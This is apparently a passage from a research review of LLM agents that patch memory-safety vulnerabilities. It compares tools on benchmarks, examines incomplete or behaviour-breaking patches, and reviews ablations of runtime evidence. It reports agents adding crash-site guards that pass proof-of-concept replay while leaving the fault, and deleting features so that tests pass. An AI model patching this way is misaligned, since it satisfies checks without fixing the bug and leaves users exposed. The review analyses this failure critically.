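Programs often have several functions that do similar work on the same data. If one lacks a necessary check, the others may lack it too, but the PoC triggers a crash in only one of them.

ContraFix, the tool that compares crashing runs with safe ones, stopped one crash but left the fault in place when it patched CVE-2021-32439 in the media toolkit gpac. An MP4 file contains tables that list the size and position of each sample, such as a video frame. Several gpac functions update these tables, and all of them rely on the same rule about how the program stores packed samples. The proof-of-concept input crashed the program through `stbl_AppendSize`. ContraFix added a guard there but left related functions such as `stbl_AppendChunk` and `stbl_UpdateSample` unprotected.

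Liu and colleagues, who built ContraFix, had two reviewers read all 184 patches that passed SEC-bench in one ContraFix run. The reviewers judged 44 of them (24%) to be incomplete or specific to the PoC. They judged 22 of 150 patches (15%) from another tool, AgenticRepair, the same way, though far more of AgenticRepair's patches broke valid behaviour.

ContraFix's result is notable because the tool already tests its patches on variants it has generated as well as on the original PoC. It replays only variants that cause the same type of error in the same part of the program, so it would probably not test the patch on an input that crashed `stbl_AppendChunk`. These variants can show that a guard is too narrow for one function, but they are unlikely to reveal that a neighbouring function needs the same guard. Liu and colleagues conclude that once a repair tool has found the condition to enforce,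 it should search for other functions that update the same fields.

### When a guard is the right fix

Adding a check is often the correct repair. Wang and colleagues' raters accepted 248 of the 305 patches as root-cause fixes, and the largest group, 85 patches, enforced a correct limit before a memory access. In many of these bugs, the missing check was presumably the fault itself.

Whether a guard is enough depends on what the program is supposed to do. Suppose the invented file format allowed names of any length and required programs to keep only the first 16 characters. `read_header` would then be right to accept a length of 40, and the fault would be that `read_name` doesn't stop at 16. The edit that only fixed a symptom under the original rules would now properly repair `read_name`, although `blank_name` would need the same limit.

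What a guard checks can matter more than where the guard is placed. In libxml2, Codex and Kumushi guarded the same backward step of the cursor, but only Kumushi's check works in every parser state.

Wang and colleagues suggest that software could automatically flag likely symptom fixes by checking where a patch makes its changes, for example whether it touches the code that produces the bad value or only the code that uses it. Such a tool could save reviewers time, but it might also flag Kumushi's libxml2 repair, which leaves the function that created the bad state unchanged.

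### Why agents may favour guards

The sanitizer report gives the agent the exact line where the program crashed, and a guard at that line usually stops the crash. Shen and colleagues infer that replaying a single proof of concept (PoC) rewards agents for adding the guard and doing nothing more.

The prompt given to the agents shows how a patch could stop one crash and leave the fault. It told each agent to target the root cause and make sure the fix addressed it, but the two commands it supplied for checking a patch only compiled the program and replayed the PoC. A narrow guard can pass both checks. The agent could write more tests, but nothing in the supplied checks would prompt it to.

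This explanation is plausible, but Shen and colleagues didn't test it. To do so, they would have had to give the same agent stricter checks while it worked and see whether it wrote fewer guards. Wang and colleagues' comparison can't show whether the explanation is right either. Kumushi wrote fewer crash-site guards than Codex, but it also had a list of relevant functions and written guidelines on what makes a good fix, both of which Codex lacked.

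Agents may also choose guards for reasons unrelated to the test. In libsndfile, Codex worked out the right condition before it settled on limits inside the decoding loop, so the report had not kept it from looking further.

### How often developers leave the fault in place

Human developers write incomplete fixes too. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete.

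They reached this figure by looking for vulnerabilities that developers had needed more than one commit to fix. They set aside cases where all the commits came within 24 hours, since these were probably one fix in several parts. This left 14.2% of the vulnerabilities, and they read a random sample of 50 of these. In 26 of the 50, the original patch had not fully fixed the vulnerability, which gives 52% of 14.2%, or about 7%. The typical incomplete fix took half a year to complete.

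The true rate of incomplete fixes is probably higher, because Li and Paxson could find one only if someone had noticed the problem, fixed it and mentioned the earlier commit or the vulnerability's CVE number in the new commit. They would have counted a symptom fix that nobody revisited as a success.

Researchers have checked agents' patches much more closely than developers' patches. In Wang and colleagues' study, experts read every Codex patch that passed all the automatic checks, looking specifically for symptom fixes, and found that 22% were. The types of bug also differ, since Li and Paxson's sample includes many web application flaws as well as memory errors. A fair comparison would require the same reviewers to grade agents' and developers' patches without knowing who wrote them, but Wang and colleagues' raters used the developer patches only for reference. We can't tell from these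 studies how much of the large gap between 7% and 22% would remain if both groups' patches were checked equally closely.

Developers make some of the same mistakes as agents. For *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from ContraFix's, collected 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel. The collection shows what went wrong in these fixes, but it can't show how common the problem is because the team found them by searching for descriptions that used words such as "incomplete".

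Developers sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the crash. Their first fix for CVE-2015-6937, a null dereference, did not solve the problem, and a later fix had to add locking to stop different parts of the kernel from using the same data at the wrong moment. For CVE-2017-5986, they wrongly removed an assertion, and the kernel could then free the same memory twice.

In other cases, developers understood the fault but missed similar code elsewhere, as ContraFix did in gpac. They fixed CVE-2016-7097 in several of the kernel's file systems but overlooked tmpfs, which keeps files in memory. In CVE-2015-9289, some digital television drivers accepted lengths of up to 15 bytes for control messages that can be at most six. The developers corrected the limit in several drivers, but others still had a wrong limit or no check.

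Attackers can exploit the flaws that such patches leave. Zero-days are vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that 25% of the zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to publicly known vulnerabilities. Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect* (2021) puts the count at six of 24 and reports that another three exploited flaws that vendors had patched poorly. Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days in 2022 were variants of earlier vulnerabilities.

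These percentages describe the bugs attackers chose, not the share of patches that fail, and a variant may be a similar mistake elsewhere rather than the result of a bad fix. Still, Stone (2022) of Project Zero estimated that more thorough patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18 zero-days found in the first six months of 2022. Four of the 18 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2021.

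## Patches that break the program's normal behaviour

Some patches stop a crash by removing behaviour the program should keep. In the invented record reader, an agent could delete the calls to `read_name` and `blank_name`. No file could then overflow the buffer, but the program would no longer read names.

### Why security and functionality conflict

A security test checks only that something bad no longer happens, so a program that does less is more likely to pass. PatchBench's security condition, for example, lets a patched program reject any input that used to crash it, as many good patches do. On its own, this condition would also accept a program that quit as soon as it started, which only a test of normal behaviour would catch.

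The agents in PatchBench had little way of telling whether a patch had broken the program's normal behaviour. Shen and colleagues asked for a fix that was "functionally correct", but neither of the commands they gave the agents ran the project's unit tests.

### How often behaviour changes

On PatchBench's three checks of normal behaviour, an average of 4.3% of results caused a new sanitizer error, 20.1% failed a unit test and 24.5% gave a wrong output. Wrong outputs were therefore nearly six times as common as new sanitizer errors.

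The same ordering holds for each agent in the table below. RoboDuck, a repair system that the security company Theori built for the AI Cyber Challenge, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol here.

| Agent | No new sanitizer errors | Right output | Unit tests passed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 80.3% | 89.7% | 70.9% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
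| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 93.9% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 56.8% |
| RoboDuck | 81.2% | 60.6% | 68.5% | 51.6% |
| Average of all eleven | 95.7% | 75.5% | 79.9% | 63.4% |

Patches from newer models seem to break normal behaviour less often. OpenHands stopped the original crash about equally often with GPT-5 (96.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (98.1%), but the share of results that passed all three behaviour checks was 13 percentage points higher with GPT-5.6 Sol.

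The output check and the unit tests often reject different patches. On average, 12.1% of results passed the output check but failed another check, and 16.5% passed the unit tests but failed another.

The output check compares the patched program with a correctly repaired one, so a patch fails if it causes a regression or if it leaves faulty behaviour in place, as the agent's patch for CVE-2022-1276 in mruby does. The pass rates also cover patches that did not stop the crash.

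Broken behaviour accounts for a large share of the failures among patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller tests. Codex had 81 of these failures: 33 patches still crashed on a PoC variant, and the other 48 failed only the behaviour checks. The split was 47 and 40 for Claude Code, and 36 and 36 for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The behaviour counts understate the problem, because a patch that crashes on a variant may also change normal behaviour.

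### Changing the result

PatchBench's task 49797 is a buffer overflow in assimp, a library that loads 3D models. A model's surface is a mesh made of flat faces. When assimp reaches a face with an invalid index, its loop skips the face but doesn't advance a counter, which leads to the overflow.

Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter instead of correcting the skip. The program no longer overflowed, but it returned a mesh with a different layout and number of faces. Software that used assimp could load the model without an error and display the wrong shape.

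Shen and colleagues treat this as a failure to locate the fault. The agent changes code that runs after the vulnerable condition, so the program either keeps its faulty behaviour or starts mishandling valid inputs.

Zhang, Park and colleagues found similar changes when they reviewed patches for the AI Cyber Challenge's planted vulnerabilities. One patch made an image program produce wrong colours at edges, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels and the patch mishandled them. Another patch, for code that unpacks archives, only had to stop links inside an archive from leading outside the destination folder, but it also rewrote relative links as absolute paths. Both patches had passed the functional tests.

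### Deleting the feature

Task 26015 involves nDPI, a library that identifies the kinds of traffic on a network. It overflowed a buffer while copying details of connections that use TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Buttercup, another system from the AI Cyber Challenge, deleted the whole block of code that extracts those details. The PoC no longer caused a crash because nDPI no longer copied the TLS details, but any tool that relied on nDPI for them would have lost them.

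Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. In a double free, the program releases the same block of memory twice, and removing the second release can be enough to fix it. The agent has to check what else depends on the code it removes.

A patch can also disable a feature without deleting it. One patch for an overflow in shadowsocks, a network proxy, added a `break` statement that left part of the encoding code unreachable.

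### Rejecting valid inputs

ContraFix's patch for CVE-2016-7445 in the image library OpenJPEG broke the program's normal behaviour. The bug involves PNM, a simple image format whose header gives the width, the height and the maximum pixel value. A valid file may put these three numbers on one line or several, but ContraFix added a check that rejects a file unless all three are on the current line. The check blocks the PoC, but it also rejects valid images.

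Shen and colleagues saw fewer of these patches in PatchBench, because agents more often add a check that is too narrow than one that is too broad. Of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output check, three were too broad.

A deliberately restrictive patch can still protect a program while its developers prepare a proper fix. The tool described in *CodeMechanic* (2026) does this by inserting a bounds check just before the dangerous access and shutting the program down if the check fails. An attacker may still be able to take the service down, but can no longer use that access to corrupt memory.

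A bounds check only works if it has the right limits. In one patch, the tool treated the position the program was about to access as the end of the buffer. Every access counted as out of bounds, so the program quit whenever it reached the check, even on valid input. The patch still passed PoC replay because the program quit before it could overflow the buffer.

### How reviewers judged the patches

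Two groups of researchers read patches that had passed a benchmark's tests and counted those that broke the program's normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues reviewed SEC-bench patches by AgenticRepair and by their own tool, ContraFix. *CodeMechanic* covers patches by AgenticRepair, PatchAgent and San2Patch for 101 bugs from ARVO.

| Tool | Model | Patches that passed | Of these, broke normal behaviour |
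|---|---|---|---|
| ContraFix | GPT-5-mini | 184 | 33 (18%) |
| AgenticRepair | GPT-5.2 | 150 | 81 (54%) |
| CodeMechanic | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 17 (33%) |
| PatchAgent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 13 (36%) |
| San2Patch | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 28 (62%) |

The two reviews used different bugs and criteria, so the first two rows aren't comparable with the last three. All the models are older than the best ones in PatchBench. But within each review the tools' results differ widely, and AgenticRepair did much worse than ContraFix despite using a stronger model. Liu and colleagues had a stake in that result, although they hid from the reviewers which tool had written each patch.

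In 82.5% of the SEC-bench cases, AgenticRepair edited every file that the developers had changed, the highest rate of any tool in the comparison, so its problem wasn't looking in the wrong files. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rate was high partly because AgenticRepair edited so much. Its patches contained 2.2 times as many separate changes as ContraFix's and often combined several repair ideas. A broad patch is more likely to include the right place, but it also has more chances to break something.

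### Edits that have nothing to do with the bug

Some patches also change code unrelated to the fault, for example by reformatting it or reorganizing a nearby function. Wang and colleagues had security researchers look for such edits in the 305 patches by Codex and Kumushi that had passed every automatic check. The researchers found unrelated edits in 33 of Codex's 153 patches (21.6%) and 43 of Kumushi's 152 (28.3%). The difference could be due to chance.

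An unrelated edit may be harmless, but someone has to review it, and it could cause a regression that the developers' tests don't cover. All of these patches had passed those tests. Deciding what counts as unrelated also takes judgement, and pairs of raters agreed on 84% of Codex's patches and 74% of Kumushi's.

Checking a patch for unrelated edits does little to help a reviewer judge whether it fixes the root cause or only a symptom. Codex made such edits in 22.7% of its root-cause fixes and 17.6% of its symptom fixes, and Kumushi made them in 29.5% and 21.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

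### Java patches written without an agent

Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, tested what a model does without a crash to silence. The study covered 64 Java vulnerabilities from a benchmark called Vul4J. The model received the vulnerable code and the name of the type of weakness, and had to return corrected code that preserved all the original functions. It had no tools and couldn't compile or test its answer. The paper names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in its introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash in its description of the experiment. Five attempts at each vulnerability produced 319 usable results:

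| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and passed all tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Failed on both security and functionality | 164 | 51.4% |
| Didn't compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Passed the functional tests but left the vulnerability | 33 | 10.3% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but broke a functional test | 1 | 0.3% |

Al-Maamari attributes the failures mainly to "semantic misunderstanding", meaning the model wrote valid Java but chose the wrong way to repair the vulnerability. Of the 164 patches that failed on both counts, 143 used a wrong strategy that also changed what the program did. Another 17 broke the rules for using other code, and four removed too much functionality.

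The damage to functionality was often small. The median patch passed 99.9% of the tests that the developers' own patch passed, but even one failed test counted as a functional failure.

Only one of the 80 patches that fixed a vulnerability broke a functional test, and Al-Maamari concludes that there is no trade-off between security and functionality. The study shows that a patch can achieve both, but it doesn't rule out a trade-off for agents. An agent in PatchBench can keep editing until the crash stops, so it may end up with a patch that stops the crash but breaks something else. The Java model had no such feedback. Al-Maamari's functional tests may also have missed some damage, as unit tests did in PatchBench.

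*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) did find a trade-off between security and normal behaviour, but in a different kind of software. It covers flaws in applications built on language models, such as one that runs whatever database commands a model writes. Between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failed repairs passed the security test but broke normal functions, compared with one failed patch in 240 in Al-Maamari's study.

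### When the code doesn't show what the program should do

Al-Maamari's results also varied by type of weakness. The model fixed 45% of the infinite loops, but none of its 40 patches for missing or faulty input validation worked. Al-Maamari suggests that input validation is harder because it requires knowledge of what counts as valid input in each application.

Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues more generally that many bugs are mismatches between an organization's rules and its software, so fixing them requires knowing what the software is for. In Saxe's hypothetical example, only doctors who are US citizens may see the patient records in a database, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are citizens. If the rule appears nowhere in the program, even a perfect reader of the code couldn't tell that this is a bug. Someone may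 first have to decide what the rule should be.

*SecProbe* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on security flaws, gives this argument some support. Some repairs required the agent to work out what each user was allowed to do and how the user's earlier actions could change those permissions. Agents that missed this wrote patches that handled single requests correctly but failed on a sequence of them.

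Saxe exempts memory errors, calling them the classic example of bugs that require no knowledge of the program's purpose. This is true of finding them, because no program should write past the end of a buffer, and a sanitizer can detect the error without knowing what the program is for.

The exemption also applies to most of the failures in this section. PatchBench's output check uses only inputs that the program could already process without a sanitizer error, so the existing code is usually a good guide to how the program should handle them. Buttercup deleted nDPI code that extracted TLS details, and anyone reading that code could see that nDPI was meant to extract them. In the OpenJPEG case, a published file format includes the rule about line breaks. A more capable model could avoid both mistakes without asking anyone.

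Deciding what a program should do instead of crashing is harder. In the invented record reader, the sanitizer shows that a 40-character name must not go into a 16-byte buffer, but not whether the program should reject the file, shorten the name or reserve more memory. PatchBench mostly avoids this question, because it accepts any of these for an input that used to crash. The tests that developers write with their own fixes can be stricter. Le and colleagues note that these tests may check whether a patch follows the software's specification, coding conventions and intended design.

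Some of the AI Cyber Challenge's C vulnerabilities required similar knowledge. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, agents confused a packet's declared length with a length the program had already verified. Another Wireshark repair depended on how the project manages the standard addresses that a protocol called GVCP uses to discover devices. Much of this information may be in the code and the published standard, so these cases are easier than the case of Saxe's medical database.

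In other cases, the correct patch depends on what the developers want the program to do. OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, had a bug that occurred when an entry's length equalled the number of bytes left to read. The program subtracted slightly more than the number of bytes left, and the result wrapped around to a very large number. The developers corrected the comparison that had let this length through. They also limited how far into the data the program could read, which changed its behaviour on some inputs that had never caused a crash.

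None of these studies measures how many memory errors require such a decision. Sarker and Lahiri's comparison gives a rough idea, since 18% of correct patches raised false alarms. That figure may overstate the share of deliberate changes, because a function's variables can differ even when the program's final output is the same.

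## What evidence beyond the call stack adds

A call stack leaves out the functions that returned before the crash, the values they produced and everything about runs that didn't crash. Several repair tools collect some of this evidence and give it to an agent before it writes a patch. Their developers usually report large gains over other agents, but the tools often differ from those agents in other ways, such as the model, number of attempts or prompt instructions. The most useful experiments are therefore ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a tool and measure how much worse it performs.

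### Listing the functions that ran

The simplest addition is a list of the functions that the program executed before it crashed. In *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe CodeRover-S, a tool that supplies one. They adapted it from AutoCodeRover, an agent that works from GitHub bug reports. The people who write those reports usually mention the relevant parts of the program, whereas a sanitizer report gives the agent little more than an error type and a call stack.

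One example is a bug in Kamailio, a server for internet phone calls. The program read past the end of a buffer in `q_memchr`, ten or more calls deep, but the developers fixed the bug in `skip_name`, which had already returned and so was not on the call stack. To find such functions, CodeRover-S compiles the program with a hook at the start and end of every function, runs the PoC and records which function called which. It drops standard library and logging functions and adds the rest to the sanitizer report, starting with those that ran closest to the crash. The agent can then look up `skip_name` by name.

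CodeRover-S also lists the variables available in each function the agent plans to change, along with their types. This helps the model write code that compiles, because it no longer has to guess which fields a structure contains.

The team tested CodeRover-S on 588 bugs from ARVO and compared it with Agentless, a tool that follows a fixed sequence of locating the bug and then repairing it. Both used GPT-4o. CodeRover-S stopped the crash in 52.6% of cases and Agentless in 30.9%. The results for the four largest groups of bugs raise doubts about how much the list of functions contributed:

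| Type of bug | Cases | CodeRover-S | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (stack or heap) | 311 | 60% | 35% |
| Null dereference | 105 | 40% | 15% |
| Use after free | 55 | 35% | 27% |
| Uninitialized memory | 47 | 34% | 32% |

A list of functions that have returned should be especially useful for the last two types, where the mistake often happens long before the crash. But CodeRover-S had its smallest lead on these types. Its larger lead on the others may come more from its ability to search the code and retry, which Agentless lacks, than from the list.

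Another of the team's experiments suggests that knowing where to make a fix is not always enough. For 124 bugs that the developers had fixed with one edit inside one function, the team told CodeRover-S exactly which function to change. It stopped the crash in 86 cases (69%) and failed in the other 38.

The 2024 paper has no ablation, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues reported one for a later version in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2026). They found that the new features together added 5.1 percentage points. That figure includes the effect of the type information, so the list of functions may have added less.

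### Ranking functions from many crashes

An agent can miss the one function that matters in a long list. Kumushi, the agent built by Wang and colleagues, cuts the list to 20 functions and uses more than one crash to choose them. It first fuzzes the program for 12 hours, starting from the PoC and keeping only inputs that still cause a crash. It then replays these inputs and records every function that runs. In the invented record reader, `read_header` would run in every crash, and `blank_name` would also run for a variant with the letter B. Kumushi gives less weight to functions that appear in only a few of the crashes, because those crashes may come from a different bug.

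Kumushi also analyses the code without running it. It adds functions that read or write variables connected with the crashing line, and functions a few calls away from those on the stack. It then removes test code and standard library functions.

Each remaining function has one or more tags that record where Kumushi found it, such as the crash stack, the free stack or a recorded run. Each tag has a weight that depends on the type of bug. For a use after free, the free stack counts most, and for a null dereference, the crash stack does. Kumushi groups related tags into families so that it doesn't count nearly the same evidence twice. The allocation and free stacks belong to one family because both describe the same block of memory. The score for a family f is:

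s_f = min(c_f, w₁ + α(w₂ + w₃ + …))

Here w₁ is the largest weight among the function's tags in that family, and w₂, w₃ and so on are the others. The factor α is less than 1, so additional tags from the same family add only a little. The cap c_f limits how much one family can contribute. Kumushi then combines the families:

s = 1 − ∏(1 − s_f)

The symbol ∏ means that Kumushi multiplies the terms for all the families. If each s_f were the probability that one family had identified the faulty function, and the families were independent, s would be the probability that at least one of them was right. Strong evidence from one family therefore raises the score, and a lack of evidence from another doesn't lower it.

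In Wang and colleagues' example of a use-after-free bug, the crash stack has a weight of 0.85, the free stack 0.90 and the allocation stack 0.65. The factor α is 0.25, and the caps are 0.97 for the crash family and 0.95 for the allocation family.

| Stacks that include the function | Crash family | Allocation family | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, free and allocation | 0.85 | 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 1.0625, capped at 0.95 | 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925 |
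| Free and allocation | None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Crash | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |

So a function that isn't on the crash stack can rank above one that is. The weights don't quite guarantee Wang and colleagues' claim that a function with evidence from two families always outranks one with evidence from a single family. A function on the crash and allocation stacks would score 1 − 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.9475, just below the 0.95 in the second row.

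After scoring, Kumushi adjusts the lower part of the ranking to include functions from more source files. The agent receives the top 20 functions with their full code and can still search the rest of the project.

### Kumushi and Codex on the same model

Wang and colleagues ran Kumushi and Codex, both with GPT-5.2, on 178 bugs. They counted a patch as plausible if it passed all their automatic checks, including 12 hours of fuzzing.

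| | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible patches | 152 (85.4%) | 153 (86.0%) |
| Of these, root-cause fixes | 129 (84.9%) | 119 (77.8%) |
| Bugs where experts preferred its patch | 68 | 39 |
| Average model cost per bug | $4.02 | $0.86 |

Experts who didn't know which agent had written which patch compared the patches for the 144 bugs where both agents had a plausible one, and called 37 of these a tie. A preference this lopsided would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0065), whereas the difference in root-cause fixes could be chance. The two measures differ because, when both patches fixed the root cause, the experts still chose the one that dealt with the fault more precisely, and then considered unrelated edits.

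Wang and colleagues attribute Kumushi's better patches to its ranking. The libxml2 and libsndfile cases support this explanation, since in both the ranking gave Kumushi the function where the bad state began. Kumushi also wrote 12 fixes that rejected or corrected invalid data where it entered the program, while Codex wrote four.

But Kumushi's prompt also included guidelines for writing this kind of fix. Under them, the agent should trace the problem upstream, reject invalid input instead of adjusting it, and guard the crash site only as a last resort. It must not enlarge a buffer to hide an overflow. Kumushi's libsndfile patch matches these guidelines, since it rejects a malformed file before decoding it. Codex received neither the guidelines nor the ranked functions. Running Codex with the guidelines, or Kumushi without the ranked functions, would have helped show which of the two explains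 the difference, but Wang and colleagues report neither experiment.

Kumushi's lead over PatchAgent, which produced plausible patches for 71.9% of the bugs on the same model, is also cited as evidence for better localization. This argument is weak because Codex did as well as Kumushi without a prepared list. PatchAgent may have done worse because it couldn't run its own experiments.

The extra evidence is expensive. Kumushi cost nearly five times as much per bug as Codex, not counting the 12 hours of fuzzing. Over 178 bugs, its model costs were about $560 higher, and it produced ten more root-cause fixes. That could still be good value for a serious vulnerability, if the ranking is what produced the extra fixes.

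LoopRepair is designed to collect more precise evidence, but it rarely obtained any in this comparison. It uses KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, to replay the PoC and follow the input bytes involved in the crash through the program. It then uses this information to suggest places to edit, each with a condition that would prevent the crash. KLEE compiled only 68 of the 178 programs and gave usable output for five. LoopRepair produced four plausible patches, or 2.2%. Because KLEE failed on most of the programs, we learn almost nothing from this experiment about whether such evidence helps an agent when it is available.

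### Watching values while the program runs

A list of functions doesn't tell an agent which value went wrong. ContraFix, the tool that compares crashing runs with safe ones, records the values themselves and divides the work among three agents:

1. **Mutator.** It changes the PoC to make inputs on both sides of the crash. For a video file, it might alter a size or a sample count but keep the headers valid, so that the program doesn't reject the file too early.
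2. **Analyzer.** It adds statements that print selected variables near the crash, runs the inputs and compares the results. It then writes a short specification that gives the place to edit and the condition that must hold there.
3. **Patcher.** It turns the specification into a patch and checks it against the original PoC and the crashing variants.

If the patch fails, the agents start another round using the evidence they have gathered, with a limit of three rounds. ContraFix also saves successful repairs and ways of changing inputs, and reuses them on later bugs.

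Liu and colleagues removed different parts of ContraFix and ran what was left on the 200 original SEC-bench cases, using GPT-5-mini throughout:

| Parts in use | Bugs patched |
|---|---|
| Patcher | 48.0% |
| Patcher, Analyzer and saved repairs | 74.0% |
| Patcher, Analyzer, saved repairs and Mutator | 79.0% |
| Patcher, Analyzer and Mutator | 75.0% |
| All parts, including saved ways of changing inputs | 84.0% |

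Adding the Analyzer and Mutator to the Patcher raised the score by 27 points, from 48.0% to 75.0%. The comparison with safe runs seems to account for a small part of this gain, because the second and third rows differ only in the Mutator, which added five points, or ten bugs. Without the Mutator, the Analyzer could still print variables during the original crash, and ContraFix patched 74.0% of the bugs using that output and the saved repairs.

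The Analyzer also gives the model another round of reasoning about the bug before it writes a patch. Some of the 27 points may come from that extra reasoning, and Liu and colleagues didn't test a Patcher with the same budget but no runtime evidence.

Zhang and colleagues' ablation of their system, VulnResolver, supports the same conclusion. On the 80-case SEC-bench set, its fixed sequence patched 48.8% of cases without reports from its two agents and 75.0% with both. Adding only the report on related code raised the score to 61.3%, and adding only the report on which assertions failed during the crash raised it to 68.8%.

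In both tools, checking what happened during the crash helped considerably. It also seems to have helped more than extra code alone, but VulnResolver's second agent could read code too, so its 20-point gain doesn't come purely from the assertions. CodeRover-S, which reports which functions ran but not the values they used, gained much less from its new features.

Together, VulnResolver's two reports also raised its score with other models, from 33.8% to 51.3% with GPT-4o and from 35.0% to 57.5% with o3-mini.

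All these ablations mainly test patches by replaying the PoC. They show that runtime evidence helps agents stop crashes, but not that it helps them fix the underlying bug. An agent that knows which value exceeded its limit could write a better guard at the crash site and leave the bug in place.

### Code structure, runtime behaviour and history

Fu and colleagues built AgenticRepair to combine three kinds of evidence. One agent analyses how data and control move through the code, another runs the program under a debugger and a third searches the project's past commits. Each sends a summary to a fourth agent, which writes and tests the patch.

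A use after free in PHP shows what the three agents can contribute. The program created a closure, a function stored as a value, that kept a pointer to the function's name. The program then freed the structure that owned the name, and the closure later tried to release the name again. The runtime agent found the second release. The agent studying the code found two functions that created closures with the same mistake, and the history agent found that earlier fixes had left it unclear which part of the program owned the name. AgenticRepair made both functions take their own reference to the name before the program freed the structure. No other tool in Fu and colleagues' comparison fixed this bug.

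AgenticRepair patched 220 of the 300 cases in the enlarged SEC-bench, or 73.3%. Smolagents, the general agent framework on which Fu and colleagues built it, patched 44.7% of the same cases with the same model, GPT-5.2, which gives AgenticRepair a lead of 29 points. Fu and colleagues also compare AgenticRepair with the previous best score on the benchmark's leaderboard, 34%. That 39-point gap is a less fair comparison, because the earlier agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attempted only the original 200 cases.

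Even the 29 points may not be due to the three kinds of evidence. When Fu and colleagues removed one kind at a time, the score on the 200 original cases hardly changed:

| Evidence removed | Bugs patched | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | |
| Runtime behaviour | 74.5% | −0.5 points |
| Code structure | 73.5% | −1.5 points |
| Commit history | 73.0% | −2.0 points |

These changes amount to between one and four bugs, so they could easily be due to chance. Fu and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of evidence complement one another, but it is at least as likely that they overlap. Each of the first three agents reads the sanitizer report, looks for the root cause and suggests a fix, so removing one still leaves two diagnoses. The fourth agent can also run commands and a debugger, so it may rediscover whatever is missing. Removing all three summaries and keeping everything else would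 test this, but Fu and colleagues report no such run.

When they gave all the evidence to a single agent, its score fell to 30.5%. They suggest that one agent struggles to interpret so much material from different sources. The plain Smolagents agent, which used the same model but received none of these summaries, patched 45.0% of the same cases. The two agents may differ in other ways, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' view that extra context can distract an agent from the right fix.

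Part of that fall also depends on how Fu and colleagues scored the patches. Their main results count a patch only if the program runs the PoC without a sanitizer error and finishes without reporting failure. This is stricter than ordinary PoC replay, but it can penalize a good fix, since many programs properly report failure when they reject a malformed file. Under a looser rule that ignores how the program finishes, the single agent scored 56.0% and the full tool 80.0%, which narrows the gap between them from 44.5 points to 24.

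The scoring rule also affects comparisons between tools. With GPT-5-mini, AgenticRepair patched 50.0% under the strict rule and 68.5% under the looser one. ContraFix patched 84.0% with the same model, so it leads by 34 points if its score used the strict rule and by 15.5 if it used the looser one.

### How much depends on the model

Fu and colleagues ran both AgenticRepair and Smolagents on three models from the same family, which shows how the value of a more elaborate tool changes with the model. These are the strict scores on the 200 original cases:

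| Model | Smolagents | AgenticRepair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 11.5% | 10.0% | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.5% | 50.0% | +15.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0% | 75.0% | +30.0 points |

The smallest model gained nothing from the three summaries and the division of labour, while the largest gained the most, so better evidence can't simply replace a better model. A weak model may be unable to write a good summary or to use one.

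For the other tools, it is possible to compare the effect of adding evidence with that of changing the model. The figures are in percentage points:

| Tool | Adding evidence, same model | Changing the model, same tool |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRover-S | +5.1 | +10.7 (o3-mini to Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| VulnResolver | +17.5 to +26.2 | +23.7 (GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp) |
| ContraFix | +27.0 | −2.0 (GPT-5-mini to DeepSeek-V3.2) |

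The size of the second effect depends on which models the researchers chose, so the columns don't establish how much evidence matters relative to the model in general. They do show that, with the models of 2024 and 2025, good runtime evidence could help as much as a substantially better model.

With stronger general agents, the advantage on automatic tests seems to have disappeared. Codex matched Kumushi's rate of plausible patches on GPT-5.2, and with GPT-5.6 Sol it passed 97.3% of the enlarged SEC-bench without any of these tools. Evidence beyond the call stack may still matter, because Codex can collect much of it itself by running the program, adding print statements or writing an analysis tool, as it did for the mruby bytecode bug.

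Prepared evidence may still help strong agents write better fixes. The best available estimate of that benefit is Kumushi's lead of about seven points in root-cause fixes, but this lead includes the effect of the guidelines and could be due to chance.

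## Whether agents remember published fixes

Every vulnerability in SEC-bench has a public fix, which a language model may have read during training. An agent that passes a task may have worked out the repair or reproduced one it remembered. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on the enlarged SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own. The agents may have remembered those fixes, but the resemblance could have other causes.

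### How a fix gets into the training data

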